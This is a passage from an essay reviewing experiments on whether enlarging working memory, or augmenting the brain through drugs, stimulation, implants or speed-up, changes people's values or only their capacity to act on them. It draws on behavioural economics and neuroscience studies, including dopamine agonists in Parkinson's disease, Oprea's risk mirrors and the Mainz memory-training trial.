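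People usually pay too much for unlikely gains and too little for likely ones, relative to the average payout. The standard explanation is that they give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Oprea found this pattern in both the lotteries and the mirrors, although the mirrors involve no chance. Participants tended to value a certain $2.50 at more than $2.50 and a certain $22.50 at less than $22.50. Across gains and losses, the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who made larger errors of this kind in the mirrors also tended to depart further from the average payout in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62.

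Oprea found something similar for losses. In lotteries that mixed gains and losses, people behaved as if a loss mattered between 1.5 and 2 times as much as an equal gain. This extra weight was about 80% as strong in the mirrors. In the earlier example with five consequences, the weight *w* on losses was one of the person's values. If Oprea is right, part of any *w* that researchers measure is a mistake. Suppose a woman's measured *w* fell from 1.8 to 1.2 after she received a memory implant. She might mind losses less, or she might mind them just as much and be better at working out what the options were worth.

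A larger working memory might not fix these mistakes. When Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, the arithmetic was much easier but the results barely changed. People seem to rely on a rough shortcut, and they might keep using it even if they had enough working memory to do the sum properly.

Measures of patience may have the same problem. In the standard formula for delay discounting, with *k* at 0.2 per month, the first month of waiting reduces a reward's value by 17% and the twelfth by only 6%. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) reports nearly the same pattern in tasks that required a similar calculation but no waiting. Enke and Graeber also found that the pattern is stronger when decisions are more complex, and that people who are unsure of their valuations are more likely to take expert advice. People who take advice presumably don't regard their first answer as a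 settled preference.

### Whether the participants understood the boxes

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and concluded that most participants were confused. Three quarters made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Most of the rest valued the mirrors correctly but still overpaid for unlikely gains in the lotteries, so the people who understood the task best did treat risk differently from a complicated sum.

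Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce Oprea's pattern. Random answers pull the average towards the middle of the scale, as they did in the lists of lotteries, so a guaranteed $2.50 would look overvalued and a guaranteed $22.50 undervalued.

There is independent evidence that the answers reflect confusion. About 21% of participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms* reports that the share was even higher for the mirrors, where 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 less than ten boxes.

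In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people made far fewer mistakes as they worked through the questions. He also points out that his critics switched from averages to medians. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of the mirrors was still wrong in the usual direction, and about three quarters of the errors went that way. The correlation between people's errors in the mirrors and their valuations of lotteries also remained strong.

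Both descriptions of the data can be true. If four people value a guaranteed $2.50 at $2.50, $2.50, $2.50 and $10.50, the median is correct but the average is $4.50. Most people who understood the task could value a mirror correctly, while a minority made large errors, mostly in the same direction. The critics make a good case that people still have some real attitude to risk when they understand what they are choosing, but they also accept that careless answers can look like preferences.

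### Training six- and seven-year-olds

Load experiments, like studies of brain damage, can only show what happens when capacity is reduced. The best evidence on increasing it comes from a school trial in Mainz, Germany, reported in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 15 first-grade classes to memory training and 16 to ordinary lessons, with 572 children in all. For 25 school days, the trained classes spent about half an hour a day on computer exercises that became harder as each child improved. The training replaced a lesson each day, usually maths or German.

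The training did enlarge working memory. On a test of holding and processing visual information that differed from the exercises, the trained children scored 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations higher than the untrained children at every check over the following year. This is a small gain. If adults' capacities have a standard deviation of about one item, a similar gain would add less than half an item to an adult's capacity, but it took a whole extra item to reverse the choice between options A and B.

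Other benefits appeared later. Berger and colleagues found no significant gain in geometry shortly after the training, but a gain of 0.24 standard deviations after six months and 0.38 after a year. Scores on a test of fluid IQ, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were 0.24 standard deviations higher both six months and a year after the training, which would be 3 to 4 points on an ordinary IQ scale. Inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, also improved, but only at the last check. Arithmetic scores didn't improve, but the missed lessons didn't lower them either.

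Three years after the training, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school, which usually leads to university. About 69% of all the children entered it, which implies rates of roughly 77% with training and 61% without. This result is less reliable than the test scores because it depends on parents' reports, which researchers had for only 393 of the children.

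Berger and colleagues tested the children on memory, school subjects, reasoning, attention and inhibition, and asked teachers to rate their self-regulation. They didn't measure preferences such as patience, attitudes to risk or generosity, although other economists have measured these in children. If the training made the children kinder or greedier, the tests would not have detected it.

The school result suggests one way values could change later, since schooling may affect what people come to care about. If schooling had that effect here, 25 half-hour sessions at age six would have changed the children's goals, but a test of their values at the end of the course would have found no change.

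### Doubts about far transfer

Gains in geometry and fluid IQ count as far transfer because the children hadn't practised either. Researchers have argued for years about whether memory training can produce far transfer.

In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of adults who practised one kind of memory task, and found a gain in fluid intelligence of about 0.24 standard deviations. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme examined 145 comparisons from studies of children and adults. Training improved performance on other working memory tests, but trained people showed no convincing advantage in reasoning, reading or arithmetic over comparison groups that had done some alternative activity. Giovanni Sala and colleagues pooled several earlier meta-analyses in 2019 and estimated that far transfer (improvement in skills unlike those trained) is close to zero after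 allowing for placebo effects and unpublished results.

The Mainz trial has some advantages over most of the studies in these reviews. The children thought the exercises were ordinary schoolwork, so they had no reason to try harder on the tests to please an experimenter. The researchers also kept testing them for a year, whereas other studies usually stopped within months. A placebo effect should be strongest at the start and then fade, but these gains grew. Berger and colleagues mention two earlier trials that also put memory training into ordinary lessons. One found no far transfer but lost more than half of its children within five months, and the other found a gain in only one maths test but stopped after eight weeks.

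This is one trial in one city, and nobody has repeated it with the same length of follow-up. The gain in working memory fits with most other research, but the gain in fluid IQ is less certain. If training usually improves memory and little else, it probably doesn't change people's values much. That is only mildly reassuring about an implant, because an implant might improve much more than memory.

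### Training and patience

One training experiment did measure a preference, namely how much people discount delayed rewards. In 2011 Warren Bickel and colleagues randomly assigned 27 people in treatment for stimulant addiction to memory training or a control version of it. Afterwards, the trained group discounted delayed rewards less than before, while the control group hadn't changed.

The groups had only 13 or 14 people each. In a simple comparison of final scores, groups of that size have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, nearly twice the effect of training on memory itself in Mainz. Comparing people with their own earlier scores makes smaller effects detectable. The trained group also didn't improve on the other cognitive tests, which is odd if greater capacity made them more patient.

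Olga Rass and colleagues tried something similar in 2015 with 56 patients who were taking methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction. The training improved some measures of working memory, but the researchers didn't find that it increased the patients' patience. This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the patients had a different addiction, but the trial was larger, which is a good reason not to rely on the earlier finding.

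If the effect is real, there are at least three possible explanations. The patients might have come to care more about their future. They might have cared about it all along but become better at keeping it in mind when someone offered them money now. Or they might have made fewer of the errors that Enke and colleagues found in tasks with no delay. All three would lower *k*, but only the first would be a change in goals.

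### Is self-control a capacity or a value?

In the Mainz trial, self-control was plainly an ability, though economists often call it a "noncognitive" skill and group it with character traits such as persistence. The children watched symbols on a screen and had to press a button for almost all of them, but hold back when an occasional "no-go" symbol appeared. A child who pressed at the wrong moment had got into a rhythm and lost track of what she was trying to do. A larger working memory could help her keep track, and that improvement wouldn't be a change in her values.

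Outside the laboratory, self-control usually involves choosing between two things a person wants. A girl might plan every morning to save her pocket money, then be tempted by a sweet shop on the way home. Her plans help to show what working memory training has changed.

| | Days she plans to save, out of ten | Days she saves |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 4 |
| Afterwards, if she is better at keeping to her plans | 8 | 7 |
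| Afterwards, if she has come to care more about saving | 10 | 5 |

In the second row, her aims are the same and she achieves them more often. In the third, she still carries out only half of her plans, but she makes more of them. Her goals could have changed, or she might have worked out that saving would get her something she already wanted. Bickel's patients had entered treatment, so many of them presumably already planned to give up drugs. Greater patience in these patients would look more like the second row.

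This works less well when the person is glad to have the impulse. A man might plan each month to put his spare money into a pension, but keep giving some of it to people who ask him for help. With better self-control, he would save more and give less. He might still care about those people as much, in which case his final values wouldn't have changed, but he would act on that care less often. On reflection, he might prefer his old habits. Better self-control would then have helped him achieve one goal but hindered another, so it doesn't always increase optimisation capacity.

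## Drugs, brain stimulation and implants

Drugs and electrical devices act on the brain directly, so they could in principle improve memory more than training does. They also raise Yudkowsky's worry from 2009, because many of them act on chemicals or tissue that the brain also uses to decide what is worth having. Dopamine, the clearest example, affects both how well people hold information in working memory and how hard they will work for a reward.

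### Too little dopamine, or too much

While a monkey remembers where a light appeared, certain cells in its dorsolateral prefrontal cortex keep firing until it can respond. They need some dopamine to do this. But too much stimulation of D1 dopamine receptors quiets the prefrontal cortex and stops new information from getting in, so the animal keeps repeating its old response, according to the review *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates*. This kind of memory is therefore best at a moderate level of dopamine.

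Suppose a person's score on a memory test is 100 − 4(*d* − 5)<sup>2</sup>, where *d* is their dopamine level. If a drug adds 2 to everyone's level, a person who starts at level 3 improves their score from 84 to 100, while a person who starts at level 5 drops from 100 to 84.

Some experiments on people fit this pattern. *Dynamic Network Connectivity* reports that bromocriptine, which stimulates dopamine receptors, improved performance in people with small working memories and worsened it in people with large ones. In *Baseline-dependent effect of dopamine's precursor L-tyrosine on working memory gating*, people took L-tyrosine, which the body uses to make dopamine. It made no difference on average, but it helped people who had been poor at letting new information into working memory and hindered those who had been good at it.

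Memory span seems to be a poor guide to a person's dopamine level, though researchers have often used it as a rough one. Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, scanned 94 healthy people to measure how fast the striatum makes dopamine, and found no relation between that rate and scores on two tests of memory span. Two earlier studies that had reported a relation included only 11 and 22 people.

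There may also be more than one curve. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* points out that blocking D1 receptors throughout a rat's body impaired its working memory, but blocking them only in the medial prefrontal cortex did not. The impairment at the "too little" end of the curve may therefore depend on some other part of the brain. If different functions have different best levels, a dose that suits memory could be too high for something else.

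The inverted U is discouraging for intelligence amplification because the people who already think best have the least to gain. The pattern may not be specific to dopamine. *The effect of fampridine on working memory* reports a trial of a drug that acts on nerve cells in a different way. The drug had no overall benefit, but people who started with poorer working memory tended to gain more.

These studies measured memory, not values. But too much dopamine could still look like a change in values to an observer, because someone who took in little new information and carried on as before might seem unusually devoted to what she was doing.

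### Stimulants and the cost of thinking

Researchers used to explain dopamine's effect on thinking mostly in terms of capacity. *A mosaic of cost-benefit control over cortico-striatal circuitry* (Westbrook, Frank and Cools, 2021) describes a newer view that dopamine in the striatum also makes people more willing to use the capacity they have.

The main evidence comes from Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort by Biasing the Benefits Versus Costs*. They offered 50 healthy adults a choice between an easy memory task for less money and a harder one for more. People were more willing to choose the harder task after taking methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. The effect was larger in people whose striatum made dopamine more slowly. The researchers also tracked where people looked before choosing, and concluded that dopamine makes people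 give more weight to the benefits of mental work relative to the effort it takes.

Suppose an easy task pays €2 and a hard one pays €4, and a woman would give up €2.50 to avoid the extra strain. The hard task is worth €1.50 to her, so she picks the easy one. If a drug eased the strain so that she would give up only €1.50 to avoid it, the hard task would be worth €2.50 and she would switch. She would also switch if the drug left the strain unchanged but made her value money 30% more, because the hard task would then be worth 2.70 to her and the easy one 2.60.

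If mental strain is unpleasant in itself, then avoiding it is a final value, though a minor one, and a drug that makes her mind it less has changed her goals by the strict definition. Few people would object, since many drink coffee for much the same reason. A drug that makes gains count for more is more worrying, because it might also make a gamble look better if the possible losses count the same as before.

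A later experiment connects this with the picture-learning task, in which people came to dislike pictures they had learned under heavy memory load. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, gave 100 people the task in three sessions, one each after a placebo, methylphenidate and sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Methylphenidate made people more accurate and weakened the learned dislike. Sulpiride made them less accurate, apparently because they relied less on working memory and forgot faster.

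Methylphenidate seemed to work mainly by speeding up slow learning from reward. People whose brains made more dopamine relied more on working memory, but methylphenidate did not clearly increase that reliance. Some of these finer results lost statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Dopamine therefore seems to have several separable effects, even within one short task. The drug also improved performance and changed a preference at the same time, although the preference was only for pictures that had earned points.

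### Working harder and thinking worse

Being more willing to think doesn't necessarily make a person think better. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested 40 adults aged 18 to 35 on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The obvious method is to start with the item worth most per kilogram, but this can fail. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, and the choices are a 6 kg item worth £13 and two 5 kg items worth £10 each. Someone using the obvious method would take the 6 kg item first and have no room for another, but the two 5 kg items would fit and are worth £20 together.

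Each participant came to four sessions at least a week apart, and at each one took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. They attempted eight bag-filling problems twice in each session. They found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs had no clear effect on how often they did. But the bags they filled on the drugs were worth slightly less on average than those they filled on the placebo.

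People on the drugs tried harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones on a placebo. They also moved items in or out of the bag about six more times per problem on methylphenidate and seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. With all three drugs, each move added less value. The first full bag that people tried also had fewer of the right items, which suggests that they were searching more randomly.

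The overall average does not show that people who gained more than average from each move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on methylphenidate, and vice versa (a correlation of −0.43). Because the drugs were randomly assigned to sessions, this is unlikely to be just regression to the mean.

These drugs raised motivation and, if anything, lowered optimisation capacity, which is nearly the opposite of a modular augmentation. But the experimenters set the goal, so we can't tell from the results whether the drugs changed what anyone wanted outside the laboratory. If an employee taking them worked longer hours, a manager who saw only the hours might conclude that she now cared more about the job. And if the drugs made her choices more random in other areas too, her friends might think her tastes had changed.

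### Gambling, shopping and sex on dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. The medical news site MDedge reports figures that Daniel Weintraub and colleagues collected from 3,090 patients.

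| Current problem | Patients on agonists | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

This survey looked at patients only once, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, doctors often prefer agonists for younger patients, and according to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026), people who develop the disease younger are also more prone to these problems.

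*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) found a stronger link by interviewing patients every year for up to five years. Among 306 people who began without an impulse control problem, the estimated chance of developing one within five years was 51.5% for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4% for those who had not. The 12.4% figure is uncertain (between 5% and 30%) because few patients had never taken an agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment increased the risk, and the problems gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs.

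Parkinson's disease alone doesn't seem to cause these problems. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. Symptoms of compulsive gambling affected 1.2% of the patients and 0.7% of the healthy people, and symptoms of compulsive sexual behaviour affected 4.2% and 3.5%. Doctors have also seen such problems in people who take these drugs for other conditions, including restless legs syndrome.

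A drug that acts on dopamine can drastically change what people do. In a report on the 2020 methylphenidate study, Technology Networks quotes a warning that people "might behave in ways that aren't consistent with their goals", for example by gambling impulsively. On that view, the drug changes what people do but not what they want.

This seems right for some patients. A woman who asks her bank to block payments to casinos, then borrows money from her sister and gambles anyway, seems to have lost control over an urge, like the smoker who wants to quit. A man who gambles every night, defends it as the best part of his life and resents any suggestion that he should stop is a more plausible example of someone whose goals have changed. Both would count as pathological gamblers, and diagnostic interviews don't distinguish between them.

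The drugs could also make people worse at learning from losses. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients on medication learned better from good results than from bad ones, while patients off medication showed the opposite pattern. In the gating model, the network learns from a loss through a dip in dopamine, and a drug that keeps the receptors active could mask the dip. This loss of capacity might lead a patient to keep gambling because losses never changed her habits, even though she hated losing as much as ever.

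The inverted U suggests why a drug that improves one ability might impair another. Parkinson's disease usually depletes dopamine first in the upper part of the striatum, where it helps with movement and some kinds of thinking, and largely spares the lower part, which is more involved in reward. A dose that restores the upper part to normal may therefore be too high for the lower part. In 2001 Roshan Cools and colleagues found that medication made patients better at switching between tasks but worse at relearning which of two patterns was correct after the rule was reversed.

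There is some evidence that doctors can at least partly separate symptom relief from compulsive behaviour. Levodopa also increases dopamine signalling and relieves the same symptoms, but Corvol and colleagues found no strong link between it and compulsive behaviour. For a healthy person who wants a better memory, the choice of drug could matter more than the fact that it acts on dopamine.

### The price of someone else's pain

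Few drug studies have tried to measure anything like a final value. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) came close by measuring how much money people wanted for causing pain. Each volunteer made 172 choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The shocks would go to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. They were mildly painful, and the computer picked one choice at the end and carried it out, so volunteers had a reason to take every choice seriously.

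Leaving out an adjustment for loss aversion, the researchers described the appeal of an offer as

V = (1 − κ)*m* − κ*s*,

where *m* is the extra money, *s* is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the weight the person gives to harm. A person with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. Each person had one κ for her own pain and another for the stranger's.

In one experiment, 89 people took either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. Citalopram raised the average payment people required for each extra shock to themselves from 35p to 60p, and for each extra shock to a stranger from 44p to 73p. A typical person on the placebo would therefore have accepted £6 to let a stranger have ten more shocks, while a typical person on citalopram would have refused.

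In the other experiment, 86 people took a placebo or levodopa. With the placebo, people wanted more money to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. With levodopa, this difference largely disappeared, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole set of choices. This result is weaker because levodopa didn't significantly change either amount when considered separately, and its effect on the preference for sparing strangers didn't differ significantly from citalopram's.

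Several capacity-based explanations don't fit the results. Neither drug changed how much a shock hurt or how strongly people weighted losses. The drugs also didn't just make people quicker or slower to press a button, since pressing it increased the harm in some choices and reduced it in others. Citalopram seems to have changed, for an afternoon, how much people minded a stranger's pain, which is about as good an example of a final value as a laboratory can offer.

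Levodopa could have this effect by changing what people believe. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how bad the shocks are for someone else, so they err on the side of caution. If levodopa made people feel surer, they would drop this caution and give the stranger more shocks while caring just as much. Crockett and colleagues also consider that not being the one who gets the shock may act as a signal of safety, and that dopamine then makes people pursue the money more eagerly.

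The study didn't test working memory, so it can't show that a dose large enough to improve memory would make people less considerate. It does show that values need to be measured separately from intelligence. A person on citalopram could have done well on an intelligence test, and the test wouldn't have revealed that she now wanted two thirds more money to hurt a stranger.

### Stimulating memory and disrupting choice

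Electrical stimulation can be more selective than a drug. In *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults*, Grover, Wen and colleagues (2022) passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of participants aged 65 to 88 on four consecutive days, while the participants tried to remember lists of words. When people recall a long list, the last few words depend mostly on working memory and the first few on long-term memory.

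Slow stimulation over the parietal cortex improved working memory by the third day, and fast stimulation over the prefrontal cortex improved long-term memory by the second day. Both improvements were still there a month later. When the researchers swapped the rhythms between the two regions, the benefits did not appear.

Grover and colleagues improved each of two kinds of memory without improving the other. This is like a double dissociation, but with gains in place of losses, so it avoids a weakness of the studies of brain damage. However, the study measured how many words people remembered, not what they cared about.

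How well the method works in younger people is also unclear. Raviv, Mashal and Meiron (2025), in *Long-term effects of bifrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation on verbal working memory*, gave 30 healthy adults five sessions of real or sham stimulation over both frontal lobes. Working memory was no better immediately afterwards but was better four weeks later. In *Dual transcranial electromagnetic stimulation of the precuneus boosts human long-term memory*, ten people received magnetic stimulation with either real or sham electrical stimulation. A week later, they recalled 23% of a set of names and faces after the real electrical stimulation and 14% after the sham. Such small studies often overestimate effects, and these two also measured only memory.

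Other researchers have tested how brain stimulation affects choices. In 2006 Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of people playing the ultimatum game. These players accepted more unfair offers than others did, but still judged the offers unfair. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex, and people then chose smaller, immediate rewards more often. However, the pulses didn't change how attractive people rated immediate and delayed rewards when they saw them one at a time, or how they chose between two delayed rewards.

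These results may worry anyone who hopes to enlarge working memory, because the same part of the brain is important for that too. People changed what they did about fairness and the rewards but not what they said about them, which is closer to a failure to act on one's values than to a change in them. Their values may still have changed somewhat, because a person can say that an offer is unfair without minding it.

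### One region with two functions

Even if magnetic pulses to one brain region affect both memory and patience, it might still be possible to improve memory without altering patience, because a magnetic coil affects a patch of cortex that contains many millions of neurons. Imagine a patch with 100 cells, of which 60 are involved only in memory, 30 only in choices and 10 in both. A coil that disturbs all of them will change both memory and choices, while a device that acted only on the 60 would change only memory, at least directly.

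The experiment shows that the coil can't separate the functions, but a finer tool might. In the experiments by Grover and colleagues, current applied to the same place on the scalp had different effects depending on its rhythm. Similarly, levodopa and the agonists have different effects even though they all act on the dopamine system.

The lateral prefrontal cortex might also affect both intelligence and choices through a single function, working memory. To turn down €10 now for €15 next month, a person has to keep the later reward in mind while tempted by the earlier one. To reject an unfair offer, she may have to keep her sense of fairness in mind while looking at free money. If the lateral prefrontal cortex keeps these things in mind, then disrupting it would make people more impatient and more willing to accept unfair offers simply because their working memory was worse. No tool, however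 precise, could then change working memory without also changing these choices. But a larger working memory would only make a person better at acting on values she already had.

The worst case for modular augmentation is that the same cells both hold information and set how much it matters. In the imaginary patch, these might be the 10 cells that do both. Disrupting a whole region can't show whether such cells exist or how many there are.

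### Memory prostheses

Hippocampal prostheses are the closest devices to a memory implant. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a test of one in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers first recorded how activity in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, led to activity in another, CA1, when a patient remembered a picture. A mathematical model then predicted the CA1 activity that should follow, and the electrodes stimulated CA1 in that pattern. The patients' memory improved by about a third.

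The method did not depend on what the person was remembering. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to tailor it to the category of picture being remembered. They recorded brain activity in 14 patients looking at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and derived a pattern for each category by removing the activity the categories shared. On a later day, they stimulated the hippocampus for four seconds with the pattern for one category, such as animals, while the patient looked at a picture from that category. Afterwards they tested whether the patient recognised the picture.

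Stimulation significantly changed memory in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, improving it in roughly 15% and worsening it in about 8%. In patients with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figures were roughly 31% and 7%. Nearly all the improvement came from these patients, which is another sign that repairing a poor memory is easier than improving a good one.

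Progress since then has been modest. The 2026 review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that stimulation based on a patient's own brain activity works better than random stimulation of the same strength. Another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, describes memory devices as "still largely exploratory". These devices help people form memories that last for minutes or longer, so they don't increase how many considerations a person can hold in mind at once.

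The trials measured how well patients recognised pictures, and there is no sign that anyone asked whether their values had changed. A few seconds of stimulation during a test probably would not have changed their values much. It is also somewhat reassuring that the patients with amnesia had patience within the normal range despite severe damage to the hippocampus.

A prosthesis that acted on particular kinds of memory could slowly change a person's values. Roeder and colleagues hope that such a device could one day strengthen the memories that matter most, such as a child's name. Someone would have to choose those memories. A man whose device helped him remember favours better than insults might be more forgiving after ten years, even if it never touched the brain circuits involved in valuing. A device that improved both kinds of memory equally would leave the balance between them about the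 same.

### A taste for Johnny Cash

Surgeons permanently implant electrodes in the brains of some patients with Parkinson's disease or severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. This treatment, deep brain stimulation, often targets structures involved in reward or emotion, so one might expect it to change what people want.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. Within six months, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He became calm and confident, and called himself "Mr. B. II".

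Mr B. had never cared much about music. He liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch songs, and his tastes had hardly changed in decades. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost entirely to Johnny Cash, and he bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing that he had stopped listening to Cash.

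Someone who listens to a song because it moves him wants it for its own sake, so this looks like a real but harmless change in a final value. The case also shows that a direct disturbance and learning can work together. The stimulation can't have contained any information about Johnny Cash, so Mr B. had to hear the song before he could love it. But even after years of listening, he loved it only while the stimulation was on. A test soon after the operation would have missed the change, and when the taste disappeared as the battery failed, it would have been easy to mistake this for a passing mood.

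Mantione and colleagues considered whether listening to the music was a new compulsion. They thought it wasn't, because Mr B. enjoyed it, felt no anxiety beforehand and wasn't distressed if he couldn't listen. They took the idea that his new confidence was responsible more seriously, since he imagined himself as the hero of a film when the songs played. If so, the treatment changed his taste by changing his mood.

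The evidence is what one patient told his doctors. Nobody switched the stimulator off without his knowledge to see which records he would choose. The electrodes were also in a part of the brain central to reward, which a designer of memory implants would have good reason to avoid.

Surveys of larger groups are hard to interpret for other reasons. *Binge Eating in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 44% of patients who overate had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement, compared with 14% of those who didn't overeat. But only nine of the 96 patients overate, so the 44% is four people. Patients who receive this stimulation have also usually had the disease longer and taken more drugs than other patients.

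Frederic Gilbert and colleagues have argued that there is little evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that a growing number of ethicists discussed changes to patients' personality, identity or sense of self, but very few studies had examined patients directly for such changes. Much of the debate relied on a few striking cases that writers cited repeatedly.

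Their criticism is fair. If few researchers have measured patients' values before and after surgery, we don't know how often those values change, or whether they usually stay the same. Gilbert and colleagues regarded the changes some patients report as a serious concern, and wanted researchers to follow patients properly. Mr B.'s doctors learned of his new taste only because he told them, and he had no reason to think of it as a side effect.

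## Faster thinking and memory outside the head

Drugs and electrodes act on brain tissue that may also help determine what a person values. Two other kinds of augmentation seem to avoid this problem. One would make the whole brain run faster without changing how its parts are connected. The other keeps extra information outside the brain, on paper or in a computer. No human brain has run at several times its normal speed, so the case for speed rests mostly on reasoning about what would happen. People have stored information outside their heads since ancient times, and psychologists have run experiments on the practice.

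### Running every part faster

Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, the economist Robin Hanson thought it "pretty obvious" that speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor should work. Yudkowsky feared that changing one part would disrupt the others, but if every part runs ten times as fast, each still receives the same signals from the others in the same order.

Another commenter replied that the brain has no single clock to speed up, because many groups of neurons keep time through their own firing. Chemistry also limits how fast neurons can work, so the proposal makes most sense for a brain emulation, which would first have to copy the person's values accurately.

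The same commenter raised a problem that would affect even a perfect emulation. The brain learns by linking events that happen close together in time, and the outside world would not speed up. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine strengthened connections in mouse brain tissue only if it arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the connection was active. In a brain running ten times as fast, this window would run from about 0.03 to 0.2 seconds after the activity. If a woman with such a brain told a joke and her friend laughed a second later, the laugh would come too late to reinforce whatever led her to tell it.

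A person with a sped-up brain would still feel pleasure in her own ideas immediately, but her friends' responses would seem delayed. After some years, she might have learned to enjoy thinking alone more than company, even though every part of her brain had sped up equally. The effect might be small, because people can also learn from delayed results by remembering what they did. It would disappear if her friends' brains were sped up as much as hers.

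Speed also complicates the definition of goal change, which compares an augmented person with how she would have been over the same years without the augmentation. If she thinks ten times faster, she lives through 50 years in five calendar years. Suppose people's values ordinarily move 1% of the remaining way towards something new in each year they live through. After five calendar years, hers have moved 39%, while an unaugmented person's have moved 5%. The speed-up has changed her goals a great deal by the calendar, but her values have moved only as far as they ordinarily would in 50 years of life.

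### Ten years in every year

Patience is the value that faster thinking would most obviously seem to change. Suppose a woman discounts rewards by 3% for each year she experiences, so that €100 a year from now is worth €97 to her today. If she thought ten times as fast, she would experience ten years before the money arrived, and it would be worth €100 × 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about €74. She would then accept €80 today instead, which she would have refused at ordinary speed.

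In general, she multiplies the reward by 0.97<sup>*s*D</sup>, where *s* is her speed and D is the delay in calendar years.

| Speed | Value today of €100 in one calendar year | Value today of €100 in ten calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | €97 | €74 |
| Twice as fast | €94 | €54 |
| Ten times as fast | €74 | €5 |
| A hundred times as fast | €5 | Almost nothing |

Her values haven't changed, because she still discounts the future by 3% for each year she experiences. But her family would see her stop saving for anything more than a few years away. If she ran a company or a ministry, knowing that her final values were the same wouldn't help the people who depended on its long-term plans.

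If she discounts by the calendar instead, €100 in a year is still worth €97 to her however fast she thinks. We can't fully tell from her choices which clock she uses, because a woman who discounts by experienced time and has kept her values will make the same choices as one who discounts by the calendar and has become far more impatient.

Whether she should discount by experienced time or calendar time depends on why she discounts. If she dislikes waiting, or cares less about her future self because she expects to have changed by then, she should use experienced time. She should use calendar time if she is worried that whoever owes her the money will go bankrupt, because the debtor still lives at ordinary speed, or if she discounts because a bank would pay her 3% interest each year.

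### Which clock people use

Psychologists have also studied whether people discount a future reward by the actual length of the delay or by how long it feels. Kim and Zauberman (2009) asked people to adjust the length of a line to show how long periods of 3 to 36 months seemed. Those to whom the future seemed longer wanted more money to give up an imaginary $75 today.

Felt time could also explain why people discount the first month of a delay more than the twelfth. Suppose a delay of D feels like ln(1 + *k*D), so that each extra month feels shorter than the last, and a person discounts felt time at a constant rate. With a rate of 1, a reward of A is worth

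A × e<sup>−ln(1 + *k*D)</sup> = A / (1 + *k*D),

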